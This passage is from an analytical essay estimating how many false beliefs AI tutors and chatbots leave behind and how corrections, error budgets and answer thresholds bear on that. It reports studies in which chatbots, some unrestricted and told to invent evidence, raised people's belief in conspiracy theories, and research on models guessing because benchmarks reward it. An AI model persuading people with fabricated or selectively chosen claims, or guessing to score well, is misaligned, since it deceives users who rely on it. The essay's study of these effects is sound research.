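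If they are right, both separate averages are too large. Simmons himself advises against relying on any of these figures because the studies differ so much. It seems safe to conclude that corrections usually reduce a false belief but often don't remove it, but these averages don't seem reliable enough to predict how many students would give up a wrong definition.

### Conclusions that outlive the claim

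People also draw conclusions from a false claim, and those conclusions may persist after the claim is corrected. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave 263 Americans a news article about a fraud that had never happened, and half then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced beliefs about the accused person's character. A second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults and corrections in several formats, had the same result.

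Correcting a false claim can leave the impression it created in place, partly because the correction doesn't disprove that impression. Learning that someone did not commit a particular fraud doesn't show that they are honest. A reader who already thinks they are dishonest would have to remember that this impression came from the fraud claim, and then notice that the reason for it is gone.

The sociology student may have concluded that Spearman's coefficient adds a ranking to data that have none. Correcting the definition removes the reason for this conclusion, but the student still has to realize that the conclusion depended on the definition. The company can't point this out to the student, because its log contains the answer it gave but not what the student concluded from it. The notice could still mention likely consequences, for instance by advising anyone who chose a statistical test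 based on the definition to check that choice.

### Texts that state the mistake first

Teachers and psychologists have developed a format for corrections called a *refutation text*. It states the mistaken idea, explicitly rejects it, and gives the correct one, usually with an explanation. For the student, it might read: "You may think that an ordinal variable is a set of labels with no order. This is wrong. Ordinal categories have an order, such as poor, fair and good." An ordinary textbook gives only the last sentence, which a reader can take in without noticing that it conflicts with their belief.

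*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 71 articles covering 10,265 people. Compared with other texts on the same content, refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. The average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 64% of the people who read an ordinary one. Only ten of the studies measured inaccurate beliefs separately, so the 0.38 figure is less certain. The analysis excluded lessons in which learners talked with a teacher or a computer tutor, so these figures don't show how well a chatbot would correct false beliefs in conversation.

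Most of this research concerns everyday misconceptions. Theories of misconceptions suggest that these should be harder to correct than a false definition that nothing in ordinary experience supports. *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (Mason and Geller, 2025) tested six common misconceptions on 95 students. Before reading texts that refuted them, the students accepted 61% of the misconceptions. They accepted 21% straight after reading and 29% two weeks later. With ordinary texts, the figures were 66%, 40% and 45%. One reading of a refutation of a page or less therefore removed about half of the false beliefs for at least two weeks, and the students lost a fifth of the initial improvement in that time.

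### Confident errors

False beliefs about simple facts are often easier to correct when people hold them firmly, an effect psychologists call *hypercorrection*. In 2001 Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then showed them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been sure of than those they had been unsure of.

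The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to feedback that surprises them. Mason and Geller's results fit this. Among students who had accepted a misconception, each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise nearly tripled the odds of rejecting it right after reading, and nearly doubled the odds two weeks later. Another possible reason is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, and that knowledge makes the right answer easier to remember.

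Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had a chatbot try to correct people's misconceptions about money. Participants rated their agreement with the misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). In one experiment, the chatbot lowered agreement by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did, and reduced it most for the strongest beliefs. In another, the chatbot worked about equally well however strong the belief was.

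Hypercorrection depends on feedback, and confident people have less reason to look for it. A student who is wrong but sure about what an ordinal variable is won't look it up, so confidence can make a false belief easy to correct with feedback while making that feedback unlikely. An exam question on the subject would help this student more than it would help a student who was unsure and inclined to check.

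Going back to a chatbot to discuss the belief may not help either. Ross and colleagues also tested a chatbot that discussed the misconception without instructions to correct it. On average, it changed people's beliefs no more than the unrelated task did, but it made some people more certain of the misconception. 27.6% of participants moved at least five points further towards it, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Having participants write down their own reasons for the belief had a similar but smaller effect.

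Part of the explanation may be that the AI model did not reliably recognise the misconceptions. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o about them, its average answer agreed with several. Newer models probably do better on well-known misconceptions. But an AI tutor that gave a student the wrong definition may well defend it when the student comes back to discuss it.

When the chatbot matched its arguments to people's own rating of their financial knowledge, their beliefs moved by 54 points, compared with only about 26 when its arguments were well below that level. People also found the chatbot less competent in the second case. A correction written for the least informed reader may therefore put off readers who know more.

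### When one chatbot undoes another's work

Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI can reverse a false belief that an AI has just encouraged. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. The typical conversation took about five minutes.

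People who heard the case for their theory raised their ratings by 13.6 points on average, and those who heard the case against it lowered theirs by 12.1. To correct the first group, the study had them read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirm that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of ordinary GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut every false claim in it. Their ratings fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where they had started. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories, ratings rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction, ending 3.2 below the start.

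This result is encouraging, but the false arguments may have weakened the correction. The correction was itself a conversation against the theory, and people who heard only arguments against it ended about 12 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 13 in the second, much further down than people who had heard the false case first. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of conversation had different instructions.

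The amount of false belief to correct varied with the model and its instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points. Of four newer models allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Corrections reversed the effect in this experiment too.

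Some conversations raised belief with selectively chosen claims that were mostly true. Someone correcting the false claims one by one would find little to rebut. A tutor could unintentionally mislead a student in a similar way. If all the tutor's examples of ordinal variables have numbered categories, the student may think the numbers make a variable ordinal.

The correction in these experiments also had the advantage of coming within minutes, while people still remembered the conversation and knew which claims had come from it. A company would find that hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues took the final rating immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show what people believed a month later, or whether a correction that arrived after a month would have worked as well. By week six, the sociology student may have forgotten where the definition came from and built other beliefs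 on it.

The correcting model also had access to everything the first chatbot had said, including its instructions to mislead. A company that learns of one wrong definition has much less information. Because the correction was part of the study, the researchers could deliver it to every participant they had misled. If only one person in five read a later notice, and it worked just as well on them, the average fall across everyone would be less than four points.

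In one way, the student may be easier to correct than these participants. Few people care about the definition of an ordinal variable the way they may care about a conspiracy, and a textbook can settle the question.

### How long the change lasts

The effect of a correction can fade. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, tracked the effects of fact-checks in two experiments with 6,983 people. Beliefs became more accurate immediately, but most of the improvement was gone within two weeks.

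According to *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of the research, the effects of a correction may fade because people don't think of it when they need it, even if they still know it. Forgetting is apparently not the main reason. In the second experiment, short reminders about accuracy made the effects last significantly longer.

False claims also lose influence with time, though in one experiment the effect of a correction faded more. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports the experiment, in which about 600 people answered questions, some after a delay. With no delay, whether people had seen a correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much they relied on the false claim, once other factors were set aside. With a delay, it accounted for 7%. Whether they had seen the false claim at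 all accounted for 43% with no delay and 15% with one.

Other corrections have lasted better. Ross and colleagues found that people's strongest financial misconceptions were still weaker 10 days after they talked to the chatbot. This is consistent with Chae and colleagues' result, because some of the effect could have disappeared between 10 days and two weeks. But Mason and Geller's students kept about four fifths of their improvement for two weeks. Ross and colleagues also cite earlier work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

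The length and kind of correction may explain much of the difference. The students in Mason and Geller's study read an explanation of 250 to 450 words, and the people in the AI conversations received replies to their own reasons for believing the claim. A fact-check tells people that a claim is false but may give them less to remember. But no one has compared these formats on the same false claim over the same period, and the studies also differed in their participants and topics.

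Whether the student retains the right definition depends largely on what happens after the correction. If the course keeps using ordinal variables every week, each exercise reinforces the right definition. If the course has moved on, the student may return to old notes before the exam and learn the wrong definition again, so correcting the notes could matter as much as correcting the belief.

### Whether corrected people get better at spotting errors

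People who learned to recognise errors would need fewer corrections. Rani and colleagues tested for this learning in their month-long experiment on real and fake news. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items, discussed them with an AI, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The AI was good at correcting particular mistakes, raising accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points.

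Using the AI did not make people better at judging news without it. At the start of the last session, before they used the AI that day, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than a month earlier, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their unaided accuracy fell further, by 15.3 points, only in the judgements they made straight after using the AI, so some of that fall may have been due to tiredness or a temporary reliance on the AI that wore off between sessions. Almost all of the 15.3-point fall came from fake items, which people increasingly took for real.

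Everyone in the experiment used the AI, so we can't tell how accuracy would have changed without it. Rani and colleagues found that people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to get better at spotting fakes on their own, while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to get worse. This might reflect differences between the people rather than the effect of the questions. It would still be sensible for a tutor that gave a wrong definition to ask the student to work out what was wrong with it, as long as the tutor also confirms the right one.

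### What a correction costs

A rough calculation shows how the four tasks combine. Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 people the same wrong answer, and the company knows who they are. The company confirms the error and sends each person a short refutation text. The table lists the assumptions, most of which are guesses.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the wrong answer (*N*) | 1,000 | Assumed |
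| Staff cost of confirming the error and writing the correction (*F*) | $100 | Two hours at $50, assumed |
| Share who read the correction (*r*) | 20% | Assumed |
| Cost of each reader's time (*h*) | $1 | Five minutes at $12 an hour, the basic rate Rani and colleagues paid |
| Share of readers who still hold the false belief (*b*) | 30% | Assumed |
| Share of those who drop it for at least two weeks (*s*) | 50% | Roughly what Mason and Geller found for refutation texts |

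The cost per corrected belief is the total cost divided by the number of beliefs corrected:

(*F* + *N* × *r* × *h*) / (*N* × *r* × *b* × *s*).

The 200 people who read the notice spend $200 worth of time on it, which brings the total cost to $300. Sixty of them hold the false belief when they read it, and 30 of those give it up, so each corrected belief costs $10. If 30% of the people who ignored the notice also hold the belief, 270 people remain misled, including the 30 readers who kept it. Spreading the staff cost over more people can't bring the cost per corrected belief below $6.67. Reading time alone costs that much, since most readers spend five minutes on a notice about a belief they don't hold.

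The cost depends heavily on how long corrections last. It would rise to $50 if only one in ten of the readers who held the belief gave it up for good, which is closer to what Chae and colleagues' results suggest.

Random errors are far more expensive to correct by hand. If staff spend $100 on an error that reached one person, and everything else stays the same, they correct an average of 0.03 beliefs, at about $3,340 each. An AI could do the checking for much less. At an error rate of 1%, it would have to check about 100 answers to find each wrong one. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, finding the error would cost 10 cents, and each corrected belief would again cost $10. That assumes the AI catches every error and never flags a right answer, which no current system can guarantee.

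If a wrong definition confuses the student for an hour, the lost time is worth $12 at the same rate, so a $10 correction is barely worthwhile. Correcting a false belief about the dose of a medicine could be worthwhile at hundreds of times that price.

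## Estimating how many false beliefs a low error rate leaves behind

How much effort to put into corrections depends partly on how many false beliefs a system leaves behind. Suppose 1,000 students at a school each ask an AI tutor 20 questions a week, and 1% of the answers are wrong. The students notice 15% of the wrong answers and come to believe half of the rest.

### New beliefs each week and beliefs held at once

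Let *N* be the number of answers a week, *p* the error rate per answer, *d* the detection rate and *a* the adoption rate. The number of new false beliefs a week is then

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *a*.

The school's tutor gives 20,000 answers a week, of which 200 are wrong. Students miss 170 of these and believe 85.

The number of false beliefs that students hold at any one time also depends on the belief lifetime, *L*. If 60 people an hour enter a shop and stay for a quarter of an hour on average, about 15 are inside at once. Similarly, if *B* new false beliefs form each week and last *L* weeks on average, the number held settles at *B* × *L*. This standard result from queueing theory holds however much individual lifetimes vary.

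If *L* is 4 weeks, the school's students hold about 340 of these false beliefs at once, or one for every three students. If *L* is 40 weeks, the number heads for 3,400 but takes years to get there. To estimate how far it gets in one school year, assume that beliefs decay exponentially, so each has the same chance of ending in any week, however old it is. After *t* weeks, students then hold

*B* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)).

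Over a 36-week school year, each student asks 720 questions and receives about seven wrong answers. This leaves about two false beliefs per student, or about 2,000 in total.

The average lifetime can stay the same even if some false beliefs last much longer than others. Suppose nine in ten last one week and the tenth lasts 31 weeks. The average is still 4 weeks and the students still hold 340 false beliefs at once, but more than three quarters of those are long-lasting ones. A researcher who followed a handful of wrong answers might see nearly all of them forgotten within days and conclude there was little to worry about.

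### Fewer errors or shorter-lived ones

The formula multiplies *p* by *L*, so halving either one eventually halves the number of false beliefs held. A school that can't improve its tutor could get the same reduction from quizzes that expose false beliefs in half the time.

But halving *p* also halves the number of false beliefs that form, while halving *L* leaves 85 forming every week. If a false belief does its damage in the next day's homework, ending it sooner won't help. Halving *p* also works faster when beliefs last a long time. With a lifetime of 40 weeks, halving *p* cuts the number held at the end of the school year from about 2,000 to 1,000. Halving *L* to 20 weeks cuts it only to about 1,400, because many of the beliefs formed too recently for the shorter lifetime to have ended them.

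### What the estimate depends on

Of the three rates used to estimate how many errors become lasting beliefs, only the detection rate comes from a measurement. The table shows how the estimate changes when each rate varies alone and when all three vary together.

| Input | In the example | Basis | Range tried | False beliefs held after 36 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 15% | Measured, as errors reported | 50% to 0% | 200 to 400 |
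| Adoption rate (*a*) | 50% | Assumed | 10% to 100% | 68 to 680 |
| Belief lifetime (*L*) | 4 weeks | Assumed | 1 to 40 weeks | 85 to 2,000 |
| All three | | | Most to least favourable | 10 to 4,700 |

The 15% is the reporting rate that Stevens News gives for the statistics course, so the true detection rate may be higher. In everyday use it may be lower, because few people look at the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots, and even the one whose references got the most attention had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Even if the students missed every error instead of 85% of them, they would form only 18% more false beliefs.

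The adoption rate is harder to estimate, but the practice scores from the statistics course give a rough figure for (1 − *d*) × *a*, the share of all wrong answers that learners believe. If learners who believed a planted error always got the problem wrong, and everyone else did as well as the comparison group, the scores imply that between 50% and 62% of learners believed the error. The school example assumes 42.5%, which gives 85 new false beliefs a week. The higher shares would give between 100 and 124.

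That figure may be too high for ordinary questions, since a learner can use an answer to finish an exercise and no longer believe it the next day. Acting on advice is also easier to measure than believing it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable automated aid followed its incorrect advice almost every time.

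The number of questions and the 1% error rate are round figures chosen for the example. At 0.14%, the error rate in the UK trial of Google's LearnLM, the tutor would create about 12 new false beliefs a week. At 3%, roughly the rate per message in the *EduWild* conversations, it would create 255.

Some measured error rates don't fit the formula. The Scratch tutor that Jacobs and colleagues studied overlooked a mistake in 31.7% of all its turns, which could leave a child's false belief in place but wouldn't necessarily create one. It diagnosed a mistake that wasn't there in 4.1% of turns. That rate fits the formula better, because such a diagnosis could persuade a child that a correct program was wrong.

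A measured error rate can also be too low if an AI model grades the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right.

Of the inputs in the table, belief lifetime has the widest range of effects and the least evidence from chatbots. A study that tested students on a tutor's actual errors after a week, a month and a term would therefore improve the estimate more than another measurement of how many errors students notice.

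### A wrong date and a wrong dose

The count treats every false belief alike, but a student who has the wrong date for a battle will probably come to less harm than one who has the wrong dose for a painkiller. To allow for this, divide the errors into kinds and give each its own rates. For each kind, multiply the number of new beliefs a week by *h*, the average harm that one such belief does before it ends, and add up the results:

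total harm per week = sum over kinds of (*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *a* × *h*).

Suppose one in 100 of the school's new false beliefs concerns a dose, the rest concern dates, and a wrong dose does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong date. The false beliefs about doses then account for 91% of the harm. If the developer eliminated every date error, the error rate would fall by about 99% but the harm would fall by only 9%.

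The weights are invented, and people would disagree about the right ones. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for spotting harms before anyone builds a system, doesn't need exact weights because it compares how severe errors are with how easily people can detect them. Severe errors that are hard to detect call for a comprehensive plan to reduce risk, while minor, obvious ones may need no action. If an AI tells a novice the wrong dose, the error belongs in the first group unless the dose is absurdly large.

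Health answers can also mislead by omission. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, cites an earlier audit on baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority of summaries omitted basic medical safeguards. A parent who reads such a summary may conclude that no precautions are necessary. An error rate that counts only false statements would miss this belief, which could do more harm than most of the errors it counts.

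It is also hard to find out how many people see the most harmful errors. In Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that he particularly worries about health searches, but that outsiders can't easily study the danger without knowing what people type into Google.

### Errors that lead to further errors

A student who misunderstands ordinal variables may draw other false conclusions from the mistake. Suppose each false belief leads to *g* new ones per week for as long as the student holds it, and that these last as long as the original. The number held then settles at

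*B* × *L* / (1 − *g* × *L*),

provided that *g* × *L* is less than 1. If each belief produces another with a 5% chance per week, and *L* is 4 weeks, the school's 340 false beliefs become 425.

This makes lifetime more important. Halving *p* would reduce the 425 to about 212, but halving *L* would reduce it to 189, because each belief would also have less time to produce others. If *g* × *L* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and the number keeps growing. In reality, the growth would have to slow eventually, since a course covers a limited amount of material and false beliefs sometimes contradict each other.

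Nobody seems to have measured *g* for chatbot errors. Vicente and Matute's experiment suggests it is above zero, because people extended an AI's bias to samples the AI had never labelled.

### The same errors, random or shared

The school's 200 wrong answers a week could be scattered at random over many questions or be the same error given to 200 students. Both cases produce 85 new false beliefs, but the students and their teacher would have to deal with them differently.

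If the errors are random and students who compare notes catch half of those they would otherwise have missed, new false beliefs fall to about 43 a week. With each belief lasting 4 weeks, the number held at any time falls from 340 to 170. If the students all get the same errors, comparing notes doesn't help them catch any, and the number stays at 340.

A teacher who discovers a shared error can correct it for the whole class, which matters most when false beliefs would otherwise last a long time. If each false belief lasted 40 weeks without correction, students would eventually hold 3,400 of them. If the teacher corrects each shared error within a week and every student drops it, they never hold more than about 85. If only half of the students drop it, the number settles at about 1,700. To correct random errors as quickly, the teacher would have to find 85 separate beliefs every week.

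Using different chatbots gives students only partial protection. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The models were older than today's, but the more accurate ones were more likely to agree when wrong, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining errors may therefore be the same.

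*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, though weaker models among the 15 would also have pulled it down.

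These percentages leave out the questions that only one of the two chatbots got wrong, so they don't mean that a second chatbot usually repeats the first one's mistake. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A student who asked several of them would therefore often have seen the right answer, without knowing which one it was.

### If a better tutor makes students less careful

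The formula treats the error rate, the detection rate and the adoption rate as separate, but a better tutor could change all three. The evidence on whether people become less careful as AI improves is mixed. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. According to a summary from the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters given higher-quality AI recommendations assessed the applications less accurately than those given lower-quality ones. Recruiters with the lower-quality recommendations spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically. Most of this difference came from experienced recruiters, so it may be smaller among beginners.

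In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by contrast, participants who used a more reliable system trusted it more but were no worse at rejecting its bad advice than those who used a less reliable one.

Laboratory research on rare targets may also exaggerate how much vigilance falls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People consistently became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but the shift was larger in experiments where they learned after every attempt whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, but a student who assumes that every answer without an obvious problem was correct may become just as convinced that errors are rare.

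Suppose the school's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. If nothing else changes, new false beliefs fall from 85 to about 43 a week. If students also notice none of the errors, the number is 50, still below 85. But greater trust could raise the adoption rate too. If students noticed none of the errors and believed all of them, the more accurate tutor would create 100 new false beliefs a week, compared with 85 from the less accurate one.

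This is an extreme case. Students can't believe more wrong answers than they receive, so at any error rate below 0.425%, the tutor would create fewer than 85 false beliefs a week, even if they trusted it completely.

### Beliefs that do nothing and beliefs the tutor removes

Many false beliefs never affect what anyone does. Suppose a student has a 1% chance each week of acting on a given belief. If *q* is that chance and beliefs end at a steady rate, the chance of acting on one before it ends is

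*q* × *L* / (1 + *q* × *L*).

The chance that a belief ever leads to an action is about 4% for a lifetime of 4 weeks and 29% for a lifetime of 40 weeks. Of the 85 beliefs that form each week, about three would do so in the first case and 24 in the second. The chance would be much higher for topics on the exam and close to zero for most things a student asks out of curiosity.

The tutor also corrects false beliefs that students picked up elsewhere. If one in every 233 of its 19,800 right answers a week replaces a false belief, it removes as many false beliefs as it creates. A fair comparison would also include what the students would have done without the tutor.

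### Headline totals

News reports often skip these steps and multiply an error rate by a very large number of searches. Popular Science's *Study* and Search Engine Land both used this method to estimate tens of millions of questionable AI Overviews an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, was more careful, assuming that only half of Google's 5 trillion searches a year produce a summary. At a 9% error rate, that gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or 616 million a day.

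Even half is probably too high an estimate of the share of searches that show a summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026, and a summary appeared for 13.7% of them. At that rate, Chandler's total falls to about 62 billion a year. But trending searches may not resemble all searches. Summaries also appeared much more often, 64.7% of the time, for the trending searches phrased as questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people with less search experience may see more summaries because they are more likely to type a full question.

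The 9% is also doubtful, because it comes from unusually hard questions. Xu and colleagues instead split summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of them. If the claims came from all of the roughly 7,600 summaries that appeared, each summary had about 13 on average, and about 42% of summaries would contain at least one such claim if the errors were independent. Some of those claims may be true and the cited page wrong, but the share of summaries with any error could be higher than the headlines suggest.

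*Does the Citation Matter?* reports that AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users. Chandler's 225 billion wrong summaries a year therefore average 90 per user, or about one every four days. The lower total of 62 billion averages about 25 per user a year.

If searchers believed the same share of wrong answers as the school's students, those 25 summaries would leave each user with about ten new false beliefs a year. The average user would hold slightly less than one at a time if each belief lasted 4 weeks, and about eight if each lasted 40 weeks. But many searchers only glance at a summary or see it while looking for something else, so the share they believe is probably much lower.

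In Ortiz's article, the data scientist David Bader calls the wrong summaries "misinformation operating at industrial scale" and argues that the scale matters more than the accuracy rate. Scale does matter to a company deciding how much to spend on a fix, because one fix can help millions of people. But the total number of wrong summaries also grows when a service becomes more popular, even if its accuracy rate stays the same.

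OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users and handles one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained the comparison. If the ratio is right, ChatGPT handles about a trillion such queries a year. An error rate of 1% would then mean 10 billion wrong answers a year, or about eight per user. If the number of users doubled and the error rate fell by a third, the total would rise by a third, even though each user would receive fewer wrong answers.

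## What error rate is acceptable

Eight wrong answers a year could be trivial for one user and dangerous for another, so we can't judge whether an error rate is acceptable from the average alone. Engineers use error budgets to set acceptable failure rates for online services, but these budgets suit outages better than false beliefs.

### Budgets for outages

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's guide to running reliable services, explains how an error budget works. Product managers set a target, such as 99.9% uptime in each quarter, and the other 0.1%, about 2 hours and 10 minutes of downtime, is the error budget. A monitoring system records failures, and developers may release new features as long as some of the budget is left. Once it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more stable.

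Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability in its services. Each further improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before, and users would hardly notice it, because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. The target also depends on the product. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for YouTube than for its business software, because new features mattered more.

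It makes sense to decide in advance how much failure to accept, and to accept less where failure does more damage. But unlike an outage, a false belief doesn't end when engineers fix the error that caused it. If the developer of the school's tutor corrects an error today, the students who believed it will still believe it. If such beliefs last 4 weeks on average, about 37% would remain four weeks after the correction. If they last 40 weeks on average, about 90% would remain.

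A downtime budget can reset each quarter because last quarter's outages are over. False beliefs can last longer than a quarter, so an AI tutor that barely stays within the same error budget every quarter can still leave students with more false beliefs each time, until they lose old ones as fast as they form new ones.

The argument about unreliable phones doesn't apply to false beliefs either. Someone whose connection has dropped loses nothing more if the service is also down, but a student who got one false belief from a textbook is worse off with a second one from a tutor.

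Google treats some failures differently. If a bug showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers worked on the problem. An AI that repeatedly gave the wrong dose of a common medicine would seem to call for the same response, however much of its error budget was left.

### When to answer a single question

A system also has to decide whether to answer each question. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *k*, and declining is worth 0. If *x* is the chance that the answer is right, the average value of answering is

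*x* − *k* × (1 − *x*).

This is above zero only if *x* is greater than

*t* = *k* / (1 + *k*).

The answer threshold, *t*, is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. It is 90% if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, and 99% if it does 99 times as much.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input when its classification is uncertain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in a slightly different form. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, declining has a penalty of *c*, and the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. The two versions are the same if *c* = 1 / (1 + *k*). If *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 80% and *k* is 4. The system doesn't need to distinguish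 an 88% chance of being right from a 96% chance, because it should answer in both cases.

The system does need to estimate correctly whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when these estimates are wrong. A model that estimates a 95% chance of being right, but is right only 80% of the time, will answer many questions that it should have declined.

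### Why models guess

Many AI models answer more often than this rule recommends. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how models learn and partly to how developers test them.

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns it can learn, but most people's birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models seldom get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times.

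Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for declining. This makes *k* and the threshold both 0, so guessing is always better than declining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they end up favouring the ones that guess.

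*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested four models on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a ten-point loss and reject the change, even though it removed nearly two wrong answers for every right answer lost.

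Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can decide when to guess. In their experiment, the four models declined to answer more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and without the consistency check, all four would have scored better by declining every question. Those models are about a year old, and some newer ones, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, decline far more readily.

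OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer, but that a model can still avoid errors by declining to answer. Even a model that follows instructions perfectly needs a value for *k*, though, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely supply one.

### The same mistake costs a novice more

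The right value of *k* depends on who is asking. Suppose a wrong answer does no harm if the user notices it and costs *u* if they don't. With a detection rate of *d*, its average cost is

*k* = *u* × (1 − *d*).

An expert who catches 90% of errors misses 10 in every 100, while a novice who catches 15%, the reporting rate in Li and colleagues' statistics course, misses 85. The same mistake therefore does the novice 8.5 times as much harm on average. If *k* is 9 for the expert, it is 76.5 for the novice, and the accuracy threshold rises from 90% to 98.7%.

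An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an average value of 0.5 to the expert and about −2.9 to the novice, so the system should give it to the expert and withhold it from the novice. The threshold is the lowest chance of being right at which the system will give an answer. Most of its answers will have a higher chance than that, so a threshold of 98.7% should produce an error rate well below 1.3%.

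This calculation assumes that a right answer is worth the same to both users. It may be worth more to the novice, since the expert might have worked it out alone. If it were worth 8.5 times as much to the novice, the novice's threshold would fall back to 90%. The calculation also assumes that an unnoticed error does equal damage to both. A doctor who misses a wrong dose might prescribe it to dozens of patients, so the expert's threshold could then be higher than the novice's.

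A chatbot usually lacks information about a user's expertise, and a single setting for each account wouldn't solve this, because the same person can be an expert in one subject and a novice in another. If the system has to use one threshold for everyone, the threshold should be based on the average harm from an error. With equal numbers of experts and novices, *k* averages 42.75 and the threshold is 97.7%, much closer to the novice's than to the expert's. Even if only one user in ten is a novice, the threshold is 94%. The system could also give a hedged answer instead of answering outright or declining.

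### A budget for a whole service

A school or a company could start from the number of false beliefs it is willing to let users hold, and work back to an error rate. Let *C* be the highest acceptable number per user at any one time, and *n* the number of questions each user asks a week. Because the number held settles at the weekly inflow multiplied by the belief lifetime, the highest acceptable error rate per answer is

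*p* = *C* / (*n* × (1 − *d*) × *a* × *L*).

The table applies this to three services. Apart from the tutor's detection rate, the inputs are assumptions.

| | Spelling help | School tutor | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per user per week (*n*) | 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Adoption rate (*a*) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Belief lifetime (*L*) | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
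| False beliefs allowed at once (*C*) | 1 per user | 1 per 10 users | 1 per 10,000 users |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 5% | 0.29% | 0.029% |

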